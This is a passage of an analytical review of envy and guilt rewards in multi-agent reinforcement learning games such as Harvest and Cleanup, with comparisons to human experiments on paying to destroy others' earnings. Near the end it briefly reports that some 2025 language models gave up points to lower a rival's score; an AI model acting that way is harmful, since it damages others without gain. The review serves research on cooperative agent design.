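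The game doesn't show how much an envious agent would sacrifice to destroy what another agent has, because the right agent gives up no apples by pressing the button, only a moment in which it could have been eating. The right agent also had no better way to close the gap. If it could have earned more itself, it might have done that instead of using the Take button. The comparison with people is weaker here than in the other two games, because generosity in the Dictator game is evidence about giving and has no direct bearing on whether people would wipe out a stranger's larger share.

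In Dictate apples, by contrast, the guilt-averse agent could only lose apples by pressing, and it pressed anyway. Each apple sent lowers the left agent's payoff by 1 and closes the gap by 2, so under the one-shot formula sending is worthwhile only if the guilt weight is above 0.5. If Hughes and colleagues used their usual guilt weight of 0.05 in this game, smoothing must have made it count at least ten times as much. The guilt term can thus lead an agent to give up its own apples to another. In Take apples, the envious agent has nothing to transfer and no way to ask for a transfer, so the same dislike of inequality leads it to destroy apples.

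### Over-harvesters, or whoever is ahead?

Hughes and colleagues argue that in Harvest, cooperators leave apples alone and fall behind the agents that don't. Envy gives the cooperators a reason to fine the defectors, and the fines make defection less rewarding. They add that an agent that has been cooperating doesn't know how to defect well and has to learn by trying. Its first attempts will be clumsy, so a fairly small amount of punishment may be enough to deter it, even if a practiced defector would still gain by defecting.

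That last point fits Harvest better than Cleanup. An untrained agent in Harvest wanders and eats little, so it cooperates by default, and punishment only has to keep it from learning to be greedy. In Cleanup, agents must learn to clean before there is any cooperation to preserve.

The weak step is the one from envy to fining *defectors*, which the theoretical argument in the appendix of Hughes and colleagues partly assumes. The theory also came late. A referee complained that the submission had no theoretical results and that the experiments looked like "cherry-picking". The referee raised the score after the authors replied, but was still puzzled that they modeled payoffs as a linear function of the number of other cooperators. The appendix also swaps the main text's symbols, so that α is the weight on guilt and β the weight on envy. Anyone who carries over α = 5 from the experiments will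 attach the large weight to guilt instead of envy.

In Harvest, the assumption is often reasonable. Agents get ahead by eating faster, which also depletes patches, so an agent that fines whoever is ahead will often pick the same target as one that fines whoever over-harvests. Envy is therefore hard to distinguish from norm enforcement in this game, and the success in Harvest is weak evidence for either one.

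Envy and enforcing restraint can lead an agent to fine different neighbors. For example, an envious agent might have recently eaten 15 apples, while one neighbor has eaten 30 from a dense patch and always left enough for it to regrow. Another neighbor arrived late, has eaten only 8, and is about to take the last apple of a sparse patch. An agent enforcing restraint would fine the second neighbor. The envious agent is rewarded for fining the first, and fining the second would only lower its own reward by 1. The two motives can diverge further when rewards are unequal. In Demir and colleagues' version of Harvest, some agents earn three times as much per apple as others, so they can be ahead without eating more.

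Badly aimed fines could also make harvesting more sustainable, so greater sustainability doesn't settle the question. An apple adds 1 to an agent's reward and a fine subtracts 50, so a selfish agent does better to leave an apple alone if eating it raises the chance of a fine by more than two percentage points. If envious agents fire at anyone who is getting ahead, agents will learn to eat less, even from patches with apples to spare. The stock then recovers, and the group may collect more apples even though many of the fines hit agents that were doing no harm.

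A direct test would record, for every fine, how far ahead the target was and how many apples were near the last one it had picked. If envy alone determines the targets, the lead should predict who gets fined, and the number of nearby apples should not improve that prediction. None of the measures that Hughes and colleagues define records who fined whom. Take apples is their only published case in which being ahead is fully separate from over-harvesting, and there the envious agents attacked a richer agent that had not over-harvested.

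## Do later experiments find cooperation or destruction?

Later experiments find both cooperation and destruction, as well as groups in which some or all of the agents stop eating. In some versions of Harvest, envious agents still outperformed selfish ones, as Hughes and colleagues found in 2018. In others they did worse, and one group probably fined its own members about 300 times per episode.

### Unequal pay for the same apple

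Demir and colleagues trained ten agents in Harvest with a deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that predicts each action's long-run reward and mostly picks the action with the highest prediction. Each agent learned independently, and every condition had ten training runs. The agents had a time-out beam but no fining beam, so no agent's extrinsic reward could fall below zero.

When every apple was worth 1, agents with an envy weight of 3 and a guilt weight of 0.05 outperformed selfish learners. The experiment supports the 2018 result using a different algorithm, twice as many agents and a milder beam.

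The outcome changed when an apple was worth 0.5 to five of the agents and 1.5 to the other five. Under the inequity-averse reward, the low earners stopped moving and the high earners ate the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the size of the envy penalty, which can be roughly estimated. Suppose all ten agents eat one apple every ten steps. With the smoothing in this experiment, a high earner's smoothed reward averages about 1.38 and a low earner's about 0.46. Each low earner trails five agents by 0.92, so its envy penalty is 3 × 5 × 0.92/9, or about 1.5 per step. It earns only 0.05 per step from apples, so its total reward is heavily negative even though it behaves exactly like the high earners.

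But if all five low earners stop eating, the penalty on each rises to about 2.3 per step, and any one of them could still raise its total reward by eating an apple. Since standing still doesn't increase their reward, their collapse looks like a failure of learning. One likely cause is that much of the penalty depends on what the high earners eat. A low earner that is still exploring at random receives large negative rewards whatever it does, so the effect of its own actions is hard to detect.

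The reward was meant to reduce inequality but increased it. This wasn't leveling down, because the high earners kept their apples. The high earners also spent a lot of time removed from play. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the low earners' absence from the area with the apples, which suggests that the high earners were mostly hitting each other.

### A fairness reward based on an angle

Demir and colleagues tested a second fairness reward, based on social value orientation. This is an idea from social psychology that uses an angle to describe how someone weighs others' payoffs against their own. The reward turns the current division of smoothed rewards into an angle and penalizes the agent for any distance from a target. If eᵢ is the agent's own smoothed reward and ē is the average over all the others, the angle is

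θᵢ(t) = arctan(ē(t)/eᵢ(t))

and the agent learns from

rᵢ(t) − w × |θ* − θᵢ(t)|

where θ* is the target and w is a weight, set to 0.02 in Harvest. The angle is 0° when the agent has everything and the others have nothing, and 90° when it has nothing and they have something. With the target at 45°, the penalty disappears when the agent has exactly as much as the average of the others.

An agent that is behind has an angle above 45°. It can lower the angle by earning more or by making the others lose, because the angle depends on the ratio of their rewards to its own. The angle-based reward can therefore encourage leveling down, just as the envy term can. Mohamed and colleagues use the name social value orientation for something else, a weighted sum of an agent's own smoothed reward and the average of the others'. Both weights are positive, so another agent's loss by itself always lowers the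 sum.

Suppose each low earner has a smoothed reward of 0.5 and each high earner 1.5. For a low earner, the average of the other nine is about 1.06 and the angle is 64.7°. Over its 25 steps, a time-out removes about 94% of the target's smoothed reward. If the hit wiped it out completely, the angle would change as follows:

| What the low earner does | Its new angle | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Hits a high earner | 60.6° | 4.0° |
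| Hits another low earner | 63.4° | 1.2° |
| Eats an apple worth 0.5 | 46.5° | 18.1° |

Eating is still far better than firing when there is something to eat. But hitting a high earner lowers the penalty more than three times as much as hitting a low earner, because the high earner has three times as much to lose.

The table also shows a difference from the envy term, under which an agent gains nothing by harming another that is no better off than itself. The angle depends on the average of the others, so an agent that is behind gains when any of them loses, even one poorer than itself. The fining beam takes 50 from anyone it hits, so under this reward a low earner would have no special reason to aim it at high earners.

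By contrast, the social part of the reward gives high earners a reason not to fire. Their angle in the example is about 32°, and another agent's loss would push it further from 45°.

### Did the low earners target the high earners?

Under the angle-based reward, both types of agent fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time removed from play. Demir and colleagues infer that low earners targeted them to narrow the gap. This inference fits the incentive, and the result is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing targeted leveling down in Harvest.

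However, the totals don't show who hit whom. If high earners spent more time near the apples, they could have taken more hits from everyone, including each other. Since the angle penalty discourages high earners from firing, they must have had another reason to fire an equal share of the shots. The obvious reason, which low earners had too, is rivalry over apples, because removing an agent from play leaves more for the rest.

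Low earners were already more aggressive than high earners when Demir and colleagues trained them with no social reward. Halving every reward a selfish agent receives doesn't change which policy is best for it, so the extra aggression must have come from the way DQN learns from smaller rewards. The unequal apples therefore affected firing even when the reward included no comparison between agents. Under the angle-based reward, low and high earners no longer differed in how often they fired, only in how often they were hit.

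The best support for targeting is that this difference disappeared when the researchers compared each agent's reward with its own past range instead of comparing raw amounts. But they also changed the weights and the agents' access to information, and those changes could have removed the difference. A count of hits by type of shooter and type of target would show whether targeting occurred.

Unequal rewards seem to do more damage than unequal beams. In another version of Harvest, every apple was worth 1, but half the agents had a beam with a wider radius. Inequity-averse groups earned more than selfish ones, fought less and left more apples for later. But they also widened the gap between the agents with wider beams and the rest on all three measures.

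Demir and colleagues also used Coins, a game in which two agents each have a color and earn reward by picking up coins of either color. When one takes a coin of the other's color, the other loses 2, so an agent can gain by harming the other even without envy. In the version with unequal rewards, when a low earner takes a high earner's coin, it gains 0.5 and the high earner loses 3. Selfish agents took every coin they could and averaged a return of zero. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation but was less effective at getting the high earner to cooperate, which had less reason to be envious. The weights in Coins were also small, 0.05 for envy and 0.1 for guilt, so these results provide little evidence about leveling down.

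### Seven agents with a fining beam

Mohamed and colleagues ran the later experiment most like the one from 2018. Seven agents played 1,000-step episodes of Harvest with the fining beam. Each agent learned independently with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The researchers chose settings on three training runs, then trained each chosen learner from scratch on eight new random seeds. Each seed fixes the random choices in one run and so produces a separate group of agents.

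Mohamed and colleagues mainly studied agents that estimate each other's rewards, but for comparison they also trained agents that saw the true rewards and used the 2018 inequity-averse formula. These agents averaged a collective return of −1,935, compared with 211 for selfish agents. Each hit lowers the collective return by 51, so −1,935 corresponds to about 38 hits per episode if the agents ate nothing. The researchers report that the agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another.

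The average seems to combine two very different outcomes. One group apparently fought almost continuously, with about 300 hits per episode, while the other seven barely fought and barely ate. This fits the wide 95% confidence interval, −1,935 ± 4,576 across eight runs. Seven groups ending at zero and one at about −15,480 would give exactly this mean and interval. If two groups had shared the loss equally, the interval would have been only about ± 3,000.

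It is unclear why some groups barely ate, since envy alone makes an apple more attractive. A heavy guilt weight could have put agents off eating, as it did in the same researchers' Clean Up experiments. Or agents may have learned early in training that eating led to fines, and kept avoiding apples after the firing had stopped.

Fines fell unevenly in the group that fought. The poorest agent's return averaged −771 over the eight runs. If nearly all of that loss came from the group that fought, its poorest agent lost about 6,200 per episode, or roughly 120 hits, one every eight steps. That is about 40% of the group's total, when an equal share would be 14%. An agent hit that often is rarely ahead of any other agent, except one that has just been fined. This looks much more like victims passing fines on to one another than like agents policing over-harvesters.

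Mohamed and colleagues also tried the weights that scored best on Nash welfare, a measure that is highest when returns are both high and equal. The result was similar, with a mean of −1,678 and an interval that again suggests one disastrous run.

Envy may not be the only cause of these fights. Purely benevolent agents, which received extra reward when their estimates of the others' rewards rose, had a mean collective return of −1,604 ± 4,721, although they had no envy term and no reward for harming anyone. Those figures fit one group near −15,600 and seven groups averaging about 390. The losses were therefore about as deep, and seemingly as rare, as among the inequity-averse agents. Errors in the estimates may have contributed, since the beam's large penalty dominated what the benevolent agents learned about rewards. In the other seven runs, the benevolent agents earned more than selfish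 ones, while the inequity-averse agents earned almost nothing.

### Two smaller comparisons

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, used inequity-averse agents as a baseline for their own reward. They trained two agents in Harvest with the fining beam and A2C, a close relative of the A3C algorithm used in 2018. The inequity-averse pair earned a combined 0.43 per step, slightly less than the selfish pair's 0.49, and its rewards were also slightly less equal. Both pairs had eaten nearly all the apples by the end of an episode, and nothing in the result suggests that envy led the agents to harvest with more restraint. The researchers trained every method in this game with the same single seed, so the small difference between the pairs could be chance.

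Wei and colleagues ran ten trials in Cleanup. All the groups began with negative returns because untrained agents fire at random, but every group, including the inequity-averse ones, soon learned to stop. The disastrous runs in the seven-agent experiment could therefore come from groups that never unlearned this random firing, as well as from groups that learned to fire during training.

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, placed two of four PPO agents near the apples in Harvest and two farther away. Inequity aversion gave the most equal returns of the seven methods they compared. Its Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same, was 0.087, compared with 0.136 for selfish agents. But the agents' returns were poor. Leveling down would produce equal, low returns, but so would agents learning very little, and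 Kim and Sycara don't report attacks. Their printed formula also compares rewards without smoothing. If they trained agents that way, the penalties would mostly have reflected who happened to eat on a particular step.

### Why do the 2018 and 2026 results differ?

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison can explain the conflict.

| Experiment in Harvest | Agents | Algorithm | Beam | Envy weight | Inequity-averse agents compared with selfish ones |
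|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 5 | A3C | Fining | 5 | More apples, heavy fines |
| Wei and colleagues | 2 | A2C | Fining | Not stated | Slightly lower return in one run |
| Demir and colleagues, equal pay | 10 | DQN | Time-out | 3 | Better |
| Demir and colleagues, unequal pay | 10 | DQN | Time-out | 3 | Low earners stopped moving |
| Mohamed and colleagues | 7 | PPO | Fining | Not stated | Almost no apples, one run of constant fining |

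The results agree that envious agents with a fining beam sometimes use it a great deal, but they conflict on whether the group benefits. In 2018 the extra apples apparently made up for the fines, while in 2026 the envious groups ate almost no apples.

The best-supported explanation is group size. When Mohamed and colleagues raised the number of agents from seven to nine, the inequity-averse groups fell to a mean of −12,818, or about 250 hits per episode. They suggest that an agent in a larger group has more others to fall behind, but add that they have not isolated the mechanism. Their suggestion is incomplete, because the formula averages envy over the other agents, which makes a single shot slightly less attractive in a larger group. Crowding is a simpler possibility, since more agents on one map will come within range of each other more often. Envy can't be the full explanation, because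 with nine agents even benevolent agents that saw the true rewards ended at −2,268, although envious agents did much worse.

The number of envious agents could also matter. In a group with only one envious agent, like some of those in 2018, a selfish agent that is fined has no intrinsic reason to retaliate, so the exchange can end after one fine. When all seven agents are envious, each agent that is fined has an incentive to fine another. None of the later papers varied the share of envious agents, though this would be easy to test.

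Nobody has tested whether the results depend on the learning algorithm either. Mohamed and colleagues used only PPO and list this as a limitation. One of their controls suggests that the algorithm matters. They gave agents a reward that only rescaled their own earnings, with no information about anyone else, and the collective return rose from 211 to 302. An envy penalty that makes rewards many times larger could therefore alter learning for reasons unrelated to fairness.

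Training length is another possible explanation. The seven-agent groups trained for 5 million steps, or 5,000 episodes, while Wei and colleagues trained for 50,000 episodes in Cleanup. Mohamed and colleagues extended some Harvest runs to 14 million steps, using agents with memory and a limited view. Their inequity-averse agents, which estimated rewards instead of observing them, barely improved after 7 million steps, and under one setting their behavior deteriorated into beam fights. The researchers don't report extending the runs of the agents built like the 2018 ones.

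The experiments also differ in how much the agents can see. In 2018 each agent saw a 15-by-15 window, while the main experiments in 2026 showed every agent the whole map. The maps may matter too, because their layout affects how often agents meet. Mohamed and colleagues give theirs as 16 by 38 cells, and Wei and colleagues describe Harvest as 24 by 26, which is almost the same area. No experiment compares maps while holding everything else fixed.

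The weights remain a possible explanation. Mohamed and colleagues publish the weights they selected for Escape Room, a game in which some agents must give up reward to let others out, and for several versions of Clean Up, but not for Harvest. We therefore can't tell how close their Harvest agents were to the 2018 setting of 5 and 0.05. Mohamed and colleagues do report that another inequity-averse learner, which estimated the others' rewards and future prospects, had a weaker envy penalty. It kept harvesting and reached 271. This fits the idea that strong envy caused the problem, but the two learners differed in more than their weights.

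The search may have selected poor weights. An inequity-averse agent with both weights close to zero is practically a selfish PPO agent, and selfish groups earned 211. A search that included very small weights should have found a setting about that good. Either the search didn't include them, or the chosen setting did much better on the three tuning runs than on the eight new ones. If constant fining breaks out in one group out of eight, it will appear in none of the three tuning runs about two-thirds of the time.

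## How do the weights on envy and guilt change what agents learn?

A higher envy weight makes it more rewarding to harm a better-off agent. A higher guilt weight makes it less rewarding to push another agent far behind, but when the reward uses smoothing, even a small guilt weight can lead agents to stop earning. Only a narrow range of guilt weights prevents harm without leading agents to stop earning, and with some settings no guilt weight does.

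### What each combination rewards

Economists have a convenient way to sort the combinations. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), write a player's utility in a two-player game as a weighted average of the two payoffs:

U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × the other player's payoff

The weight w equals ρ when the player is ahead and σ when it is behind. The Fehr–Schmidt utility fits this form. A player with payoff x that is behind an opponent with payoff y has a utility of x − α(y − x), or (1 + α)x − αy, so σ is −α. The same rearrangement for a player that is ahead shows that ρ is β. The weight w also falls when the other player has behaved unfairly, which the Fehr–Schmidt formula cannot represent.

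Charness and Rabin call players competitive if they put no positive weight on the other player's payoff, whether they are behind or ahead. Difference-averse players put negative weight on it when behind and positive weight when ahead. Players with social-welfare preferences (welfare-minded players) put positive weight on it in both positions, and at least as much when ahead as when behind. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, a welfare-minded player has a negative envy weight, so it prefers that a richer opponent gain.

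The table applies the original formula, which counts each gap once, and keeps β below 1.

| Weights | Gains from harming an agent ahead? | Gains from harming an agent behind? | Gains from discarding its own payoff? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy only | Yes, if cheap enough | No | No | Between competitive and difference-averse |
| Guilt only | No | No | No | Between difference-averse and welfare-minded |
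| Both, envy larger | Yes, if cheap enough and the target doesn't end up too far behind | No | No | Difference-averse |
| Both, guilt larger | As above, but less excess damage cancels the gain | No | No | Difference-averse |
| Negative β, with α at least as large in size | Yes, if cheap enough, and excess damage adds to the gain | Yes, if cheap enough | No | Competitive |
| Negative α, with β at least as large in size | No | No | No | Welfare-minded |

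Fehr and Schmidt exclude agents that weight guilt more than envy, but Charness and Rabin's difference-averse class includes them. Demir and colleagues used such weights in Coins, with 0.05 for envy and 0.1 for guilt.

Fehr and Schmidt also exclude a negative β, which means pleasure in being ahead. They believed that such people exist but have almost no effect on equilibrium behavior in the experiments they studied. That may not hold for the fining beam, because the punisher gives up much less per unit of harm. In a group of four where a punisher loses 0.2 per unit of damage, a player ahead of everyone gains from punishing only if β is below −1.5, but with the fining beam, −0.07 is enough. An agent with such a β would also gain as much from a second fine on the same target as from the first, whereas an envious agent gains nothing more from harming a target that is no longer ahead.

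### Envy alone can produce turn-taking or deadlock

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020), in *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, tested envy without guilt in a coordination game called Battle of the Exes. On each trial, two agents each head for one of two spots. One spot gives a high reward h and the other a low reward l, but if both agents go to the same spot, neither gets anything. The agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action. The envy term compared the two agents' total rewards over the last two trials.

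Comparing two trials at a time favors taking turns, because both agents then have the same total, h + l, and neither incurs a penalty. If one agent always takes the high reward, the other falls behind by 2(h − l) and its reward per trial is

l − 2α(h − l)

With α = 0.5 this equals 2l − h, which is negative if the high reward is more than twice the low one. An agent in that position would do better to follow its opponent to the high spot every time, so that both get nothing. It would be leveling down by giving up l to deprive its opponent of h. Blocking can also push the opponent to try the other spot, so the same incentive may help the pair start taking turns.

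Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla trained 100 pairs of agents for 10,000 episodes and found that an envy weight of 0.5 made turn-taking appear sooner. Some pairs tied forever, and they suggested that these pairs may have needed more training. Their fairness score divides the number of high rewards won by the less successful agent by the number won by the other, and they set it to 1 if neither wins any. A pair that deadlocks throughout the measured period therefore gets the same perfect score as a pair that takes turns, so we can't tell from average fairness alone how often envy led to each outcome.

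### How much guilt would stop a fine?

A guilt term can discourage a fine only through the damage that goes beyond closing the gap. Suppose there are five agents and the shooter has an envy weight of 5. The target is 3 ahead of it, and the other three agents are more than 1 behind it. A fine costs the shooter 1 and the target 50, with these effects on the shooter's utility:

- It pays 1 for the shot.
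- It no longer trails the target, which removes an envy penalty of 5 × 3/4 = 3.75.
- It now leads the target by 46, while its leads over the other three shrink by 1 each. Its leads grow by 43 in total, which adds a guilt penalty of 43β/4 = 10.75β.

The net gain is therefore

2.75 − 10.75β

Guilt deters the shooter from imposing the fine only if β is above about 0.26. At 0.05, the best guilt weight in the 2018 experiments, the shooter still gains about 2.21 from the fine, which is coincidentally exactly what it would gain from eating an apple. Guilt at that level removes the fine's advantage over an apple, but the shooter still gains by firing when it has nothing to eat.

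When the target's lead is larger, more of the damage reduces envy and less of it adds guilt. If the target leads by 10, the shooter gains 11.5 − 9β, which is positive for every β below 1, the limit Fehr and Schmidt set. Within that limit, no guilt weight can prevent the fine once the lead exceeds about 8.3. At a lead of 3, if the shooter could choose a fine of 4 instead of 50, the two agents would end up level and guilt would give the shooter no reason to hold back.

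Hughes and colleagues probably gave each agent in their 2018 experiments only one of the two weights and set the other to zero, though they never say so. They report results for envious and guilt-averse agents separately, with different strengths in different games, and their theoretical argument adds one term at a time. However, the best values they found, 5 and 0.05, could describe a single agent with both weights. If each agent had only one, the envious agents had no guilt term to discourage excessive fines, which would fit the large losses in Harvest.

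Demir and colleagues combined the envy and guilt terms in Harvest, but with a time-out beam. A target hit by this beam usually loses only a few apples, so overshooting mattered much less.

### When guilt makes agents stop earning

Fehr and Schmidt's upper limit of 1 on β rules out players that throw away money just to reduce a lead. If a player is ahead of all N − 1 others and gives up one unit, each lead shrinks by 1, and so does the average lead. The player loses 1 in payoff and its guilt penalty falls by β, so the sacrifice is worthwhile only if β is above 1, regardless of the number of players.

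Smoothing makes this limit much lower, because one apple adds to the agent's lead for many steps. If the lead lasts and nobody else earns anything, the total guilt penalty for the apple is β/(1 − γ²λ). An agent ahead of everyone else therefore gains by leaving an apple uneaten when

β > 1 − γ²λ

With γ at 0.99, the limit is about 0.12 if λ is 0.9 and 0.04 if λ is 0.975. It is higher if the others soon catch up, because the penalty then ends sooner. It is also higher for an agent that leads only some of the others, and an agent that is behind someone has an extra reason to eat, because eating reduces its envy penalty.

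These limits make it harder to use guilt to restrain an envious agent. In the overshoot example, smoothing with λ at 0.9 raises the minimum guilt weight from 0.26 to about 0.34 if the fine is to be prevented, because the shooter's own loss of 1 now counts for little. The new minimum is almost three times the weight at which a leading agent would rather not eat, so any weight high enough to prevent the fine also discourages eating. Without smoothing, a designer could choose any β between 0.26 and 1.

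Leaving an apple uneaten can be useful, since it may let the patch regrow in Harvest or, elsewhere, leave the apple for a poorer agent. But it can also keep a whole group from eating. If five agents have nothing and β is above the limit, the first to eat will get ahead of the other four and its total reward will fall. Each agent does better to wait until another has eaten, so all five can remain equal without any attacks while apples go to waste, even though they would all gain by eating at the same rate.

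In Clean Up, Mohamed and colleagues' version of Cleanup, agents that observed each other's true rewards and had a strong penalty for being ahead harvested nothing in any of the runs used for tuning. The researchers suggest that the reward overstates how far a cleaner is behind an agent that has just eaten, because it doesn't count the apples about to grow for the cleaner. They did not test this explanation directly, and the limit above suggests that agents could stop harvesting without this error, because the penalty for the first apple can outweigh the apple even if no one is cleaning.

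Crediting each agent with the apples it could expect to eat, as well as those it had already eaten, reduced the apparent gap. This expectation came from another agent's estimate of the value of being in the first agent's position. With five agents, the change roughly doubled the collective return of the inequity-averse agents that estimated each other's rewards, to 1,353, compared with 964 for those that saw the true rewards and had a weak guilt weight. The poorest agent earned about 252 instead of 96.

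The same forecast hurt agents when they could see only a 15-by-15 window. An agent then had to judge another's prospects from a view of the map that it might never have had itself. Agents with both true rewards and the forecast ate nothing, while agents with true rewards alone reached 573, although the two groups used separately chosen settings. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the agents were reacting to gaps that did not exist. If so, an agent can give up its own payoff because it wrongly estimates that it is ahead.

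### The weights that researchers chose

Hughes and colleagues and Mohamed and colleagues both searched for good weights, but the results vary a great deal between games.

| Experiment | Envy weight | Guilt weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, Harvest and Cleanup | 5 | 0.05, probably in separate agents |
| Demir and colleagues, Harvest | 3 | 0.05 |
| Demir and colleagues, Coins | 0.05 | 0.1 |
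| Mohamed and colleagues, Clean Up with three or seven agents, true rewards | 0 | 0.03 |
| Mohamed and colleagues, Clean Up with seven agents, estimated rewards | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| Mohamed and colleagues, Escape Room with five agents | 0 | 1 |

Among these experiments, a large envy weight improved results only in Harvest, where an agent can help the commons by keeping others away from the apples. In games where some agents must do work that earns them no reward, the search by Mohamed and colleagues set envy to zero or close to it. Escape Room shows why. At least three of the five agents must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 each, so that any agent at the door can earn 10. If three pull and two leave, each puller ends up 11 behind each agent that leaves. An envy weight of α would subtract a further 5.5α from each puller's reward.

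Guilt has the opposite effect. Suppose two agents are pulling and a third holds back. The third agent is 1 ahead of each puller, so with β = 1 its guilt penalty is at least 0.5 on every step. An episode lasts up to five steps, so the agent loses at least 2.5 if it holds back throughout. If it joins the other two, it gives up only 1 and the door opens. With these weights and true rewards, the groups reached the best possible return of 17.

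A guilt weight of 1 would stop agents from eating in Clean Up, but it doesn't stop them from leaving in Escape Room. An agent that earns 10 at the door is 11 ahead of each of the three pullers and incurs a guilt penalty of 8.25, so it still gains 1.75. The episode then ends, so smoothing can't repeat the penalty on later steps. The effect of a given weight can therefore depend heavily on how long agents keep playing after a gap opens.

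The guilt weight of 0.03 in Clean Up is below the level at which a leader stops eating, unless λ was above about 0.99. Three agents with this weight earned 820 together, compared with 373 for three selfish agents. Seven agents earned 345, compared with 313 for seven selfish agents, and that difference was well within the uncertainty. The envy weight was zero, so the weaker result with seven agents can't be due to each agent having more others to fall behind, which is the reason Mohamed and colleagues suggest for larger groups doing worse.

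The division by N − 1 is a better explanation. An eater that is ahead of one cleaner by g incurs a guilt penalty of βg/2 in a group of three but only βg/6 in a group of seven, so its motive to help that cleaner is a third as strong in the larger group. The limit on β does not rise to compensate, because an agent that eats first is ahead of everyone in a group of any size.

However, seven agents that estimated each other's rewards reached 1,069 with a guilt weight of 0.1 and no forecast of future apples. Their estimates were very accurate, and their reward otherwise differed from the one based on true rewards only in leaving out the social term for the first 20,000 of 5 million steps. It is therefore unclear why a stronger weight failed with true rewards, though tuning on only three runs may have missed a better setting.

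In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to take a weight from human data instead of searching for one. In an experiment, 40 people chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for themselves and a partner. Mehta and Shah estimated how much worse participants felt about a partner's bad outcome when they had made the choice themselves. This gave a weight of 1.118, which Mehta and Shah used to penalize an agent when its risky choice left its partner with less than the lottery's average payoff. This penalty resembles guilt, but it doesn't compare the two agents' payoffs.

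Agents with this weight chose the safe option 46% of the time, close to the human rate of 48%, while selfish agents chose it 10% of the time. The gap between the two agents' returns fell by 39%, and their combined return fell by 19%. Mehta and Shah do not make clear whether the combined return includes the guilt penalty. If it does, much of the 19% fall may come from the penalty rather than from lower payoffs.

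The experiment shows that a stronger penalty can make agents more cautious on a partner's behalf, but the match with human behavior gives little reason to prefer a weight of 1.118 over another value. The weight's standard error was 7.39, so the data are compatible with much larger weights and with negative ones. Each condition also had only one training run.

### Guilt-averse agents in mixed groups

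A designer who trains every agent can give them all the same guilt weight, but in other settings some agents may be selfish. Hughes and colleagues call their guilt-averse agents "quite exploitable" and cite as evidence that cooperation required the whole group to be guilt-averse. (Elsewhere they say only that a large proportion must be.) This shows that guilt can fail in a mixed group, which is not quite the same as exploitation, because the selfish agents also earn nothing if nobody cleans the river. Without separate returns for each type of agent, it is unclear whether the selfish ones benefited.

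The Dictate apples game shows how selfish agents could profit from guilt-averse ones. One agent starts with 20 apples and can send those it hasn't eaten to the other, which starts with none. Suppose a guilt-averse agent eats 10 and sends 10, while a selfish agent eats all 20. If they each take one turn as the sender, the guilt-averse agent ends with 10 apples and the selfish agent with 30. Two guilt-averse agents would end with 20 each. The guilt term depends only on the payoffs, so the guilt-averse agent sends just as many apples to a partner that never sends any back.

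Envy can protect a guilt-averse agent, but it has a drawback. Suppose four players have 10 units each in a public-goods game without punishment, and each unit contributed gives every player 0.7 units. One player is selfish and keeps everything. The other three have a guilt weight of 0.6 and contribute everything, so they end with 21 units each while the selfish player ends with 31.

If one contributor withholds a unit, its own payoff rises by 0.3, but it moves ahead of the other two contributors and incurs a guilt penalty of 0.4. With no envy, it keeps contributing and the selfish player keeps benefiting. If the contributors have an envy weight of 1, withholding a unit also narrows the gap to the selfish player, which is worth another 0.33, so each contributor gains by withholding. They keep withholding until nobody contributes and all four players have 10.

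The contributors are no longer exploited, but each has lost 11 and the selfish player has lost 21. This is leveling down, even though no player could fine another and each contributor only kept its own money. The contributors are worse off even by their own inequity-averse utility, which falls from 17.7 to 10.

Fehr and Schmidt had noted that a single selfish player can cause everyone to stop contributing in this way, even if the others care strongly about fairness. The enforcers in their model can prevent this only because they can punish.

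The lone envious agent with a fining beam may have played a similar role in Harvest. This suggests combining guilt-averse agents that do the work with an envious agent that fines free riders. Hughes and colleagues expect that harder problems will need a hybrid approach, and say that the designer would also have to choose the mix of agents. But they mixed inequity-averse agents only with selfish ones. An envious agent would have as much reason to fine a guilt-averse agent as a selfish one that was equally far ahead, so adding an envious agent could protect the guilt-averse agents or take away much of what they earn.

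## Do people and language models pay to bring down someone who is ahead?

Many people will pay to reduce the payoff of someone who is ahead, even when they gain nothing by it. They are much more willing to do so if that person has harmed them or has an advantage they consider undeserved, but the inequity-averse reward does not include either factor. Some language models from 2025 also gave up points to lower a rival's score, though the experiment can't establish whether envy was the reason.

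The envious agents in Take apples destroyed a richer agent's apples. People might act similarly, since Fehr and Schmidt wrote their formula to describe people. The Dictator game can't test this because it only measures giving, but other experiments have let people destroy someone else's payoff.

### Burning other people's money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) had 116 people play for real money in groups of four. The players first built up winnings by betting over ten rounds. Two players in each group got extra money to bet with and later a gift of 500 doblons, the experiment's currency. Everyone knew that these two were chosen by the alphabetical order of surnames. The favored players reached the final stage with about £11 on average, and the others with about £6.

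Each player could then pay to destroy, or "burn", any other player's money. Burning one unit cost 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 units, depending on the session, and nobody received the burned money. Even so, 62.5% of the players burned, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings.

Confusion explains little of the burning. In about half of the sessions, the experimenters added a spoken explanation stressing that nobody could gain by burning. Among players who seemed to understand the rules, the explanation lowered the share of burners from 67% to 58%, but the average loss rose from 46% to 58% of earnings.

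In the main sessions, most burners burned the richest of the other three players at least as heavily as the second richest, and the second richest at least as heavily as the poorest. This was true of 81% of burners among the two poorer players and 71% among the two richer ones.

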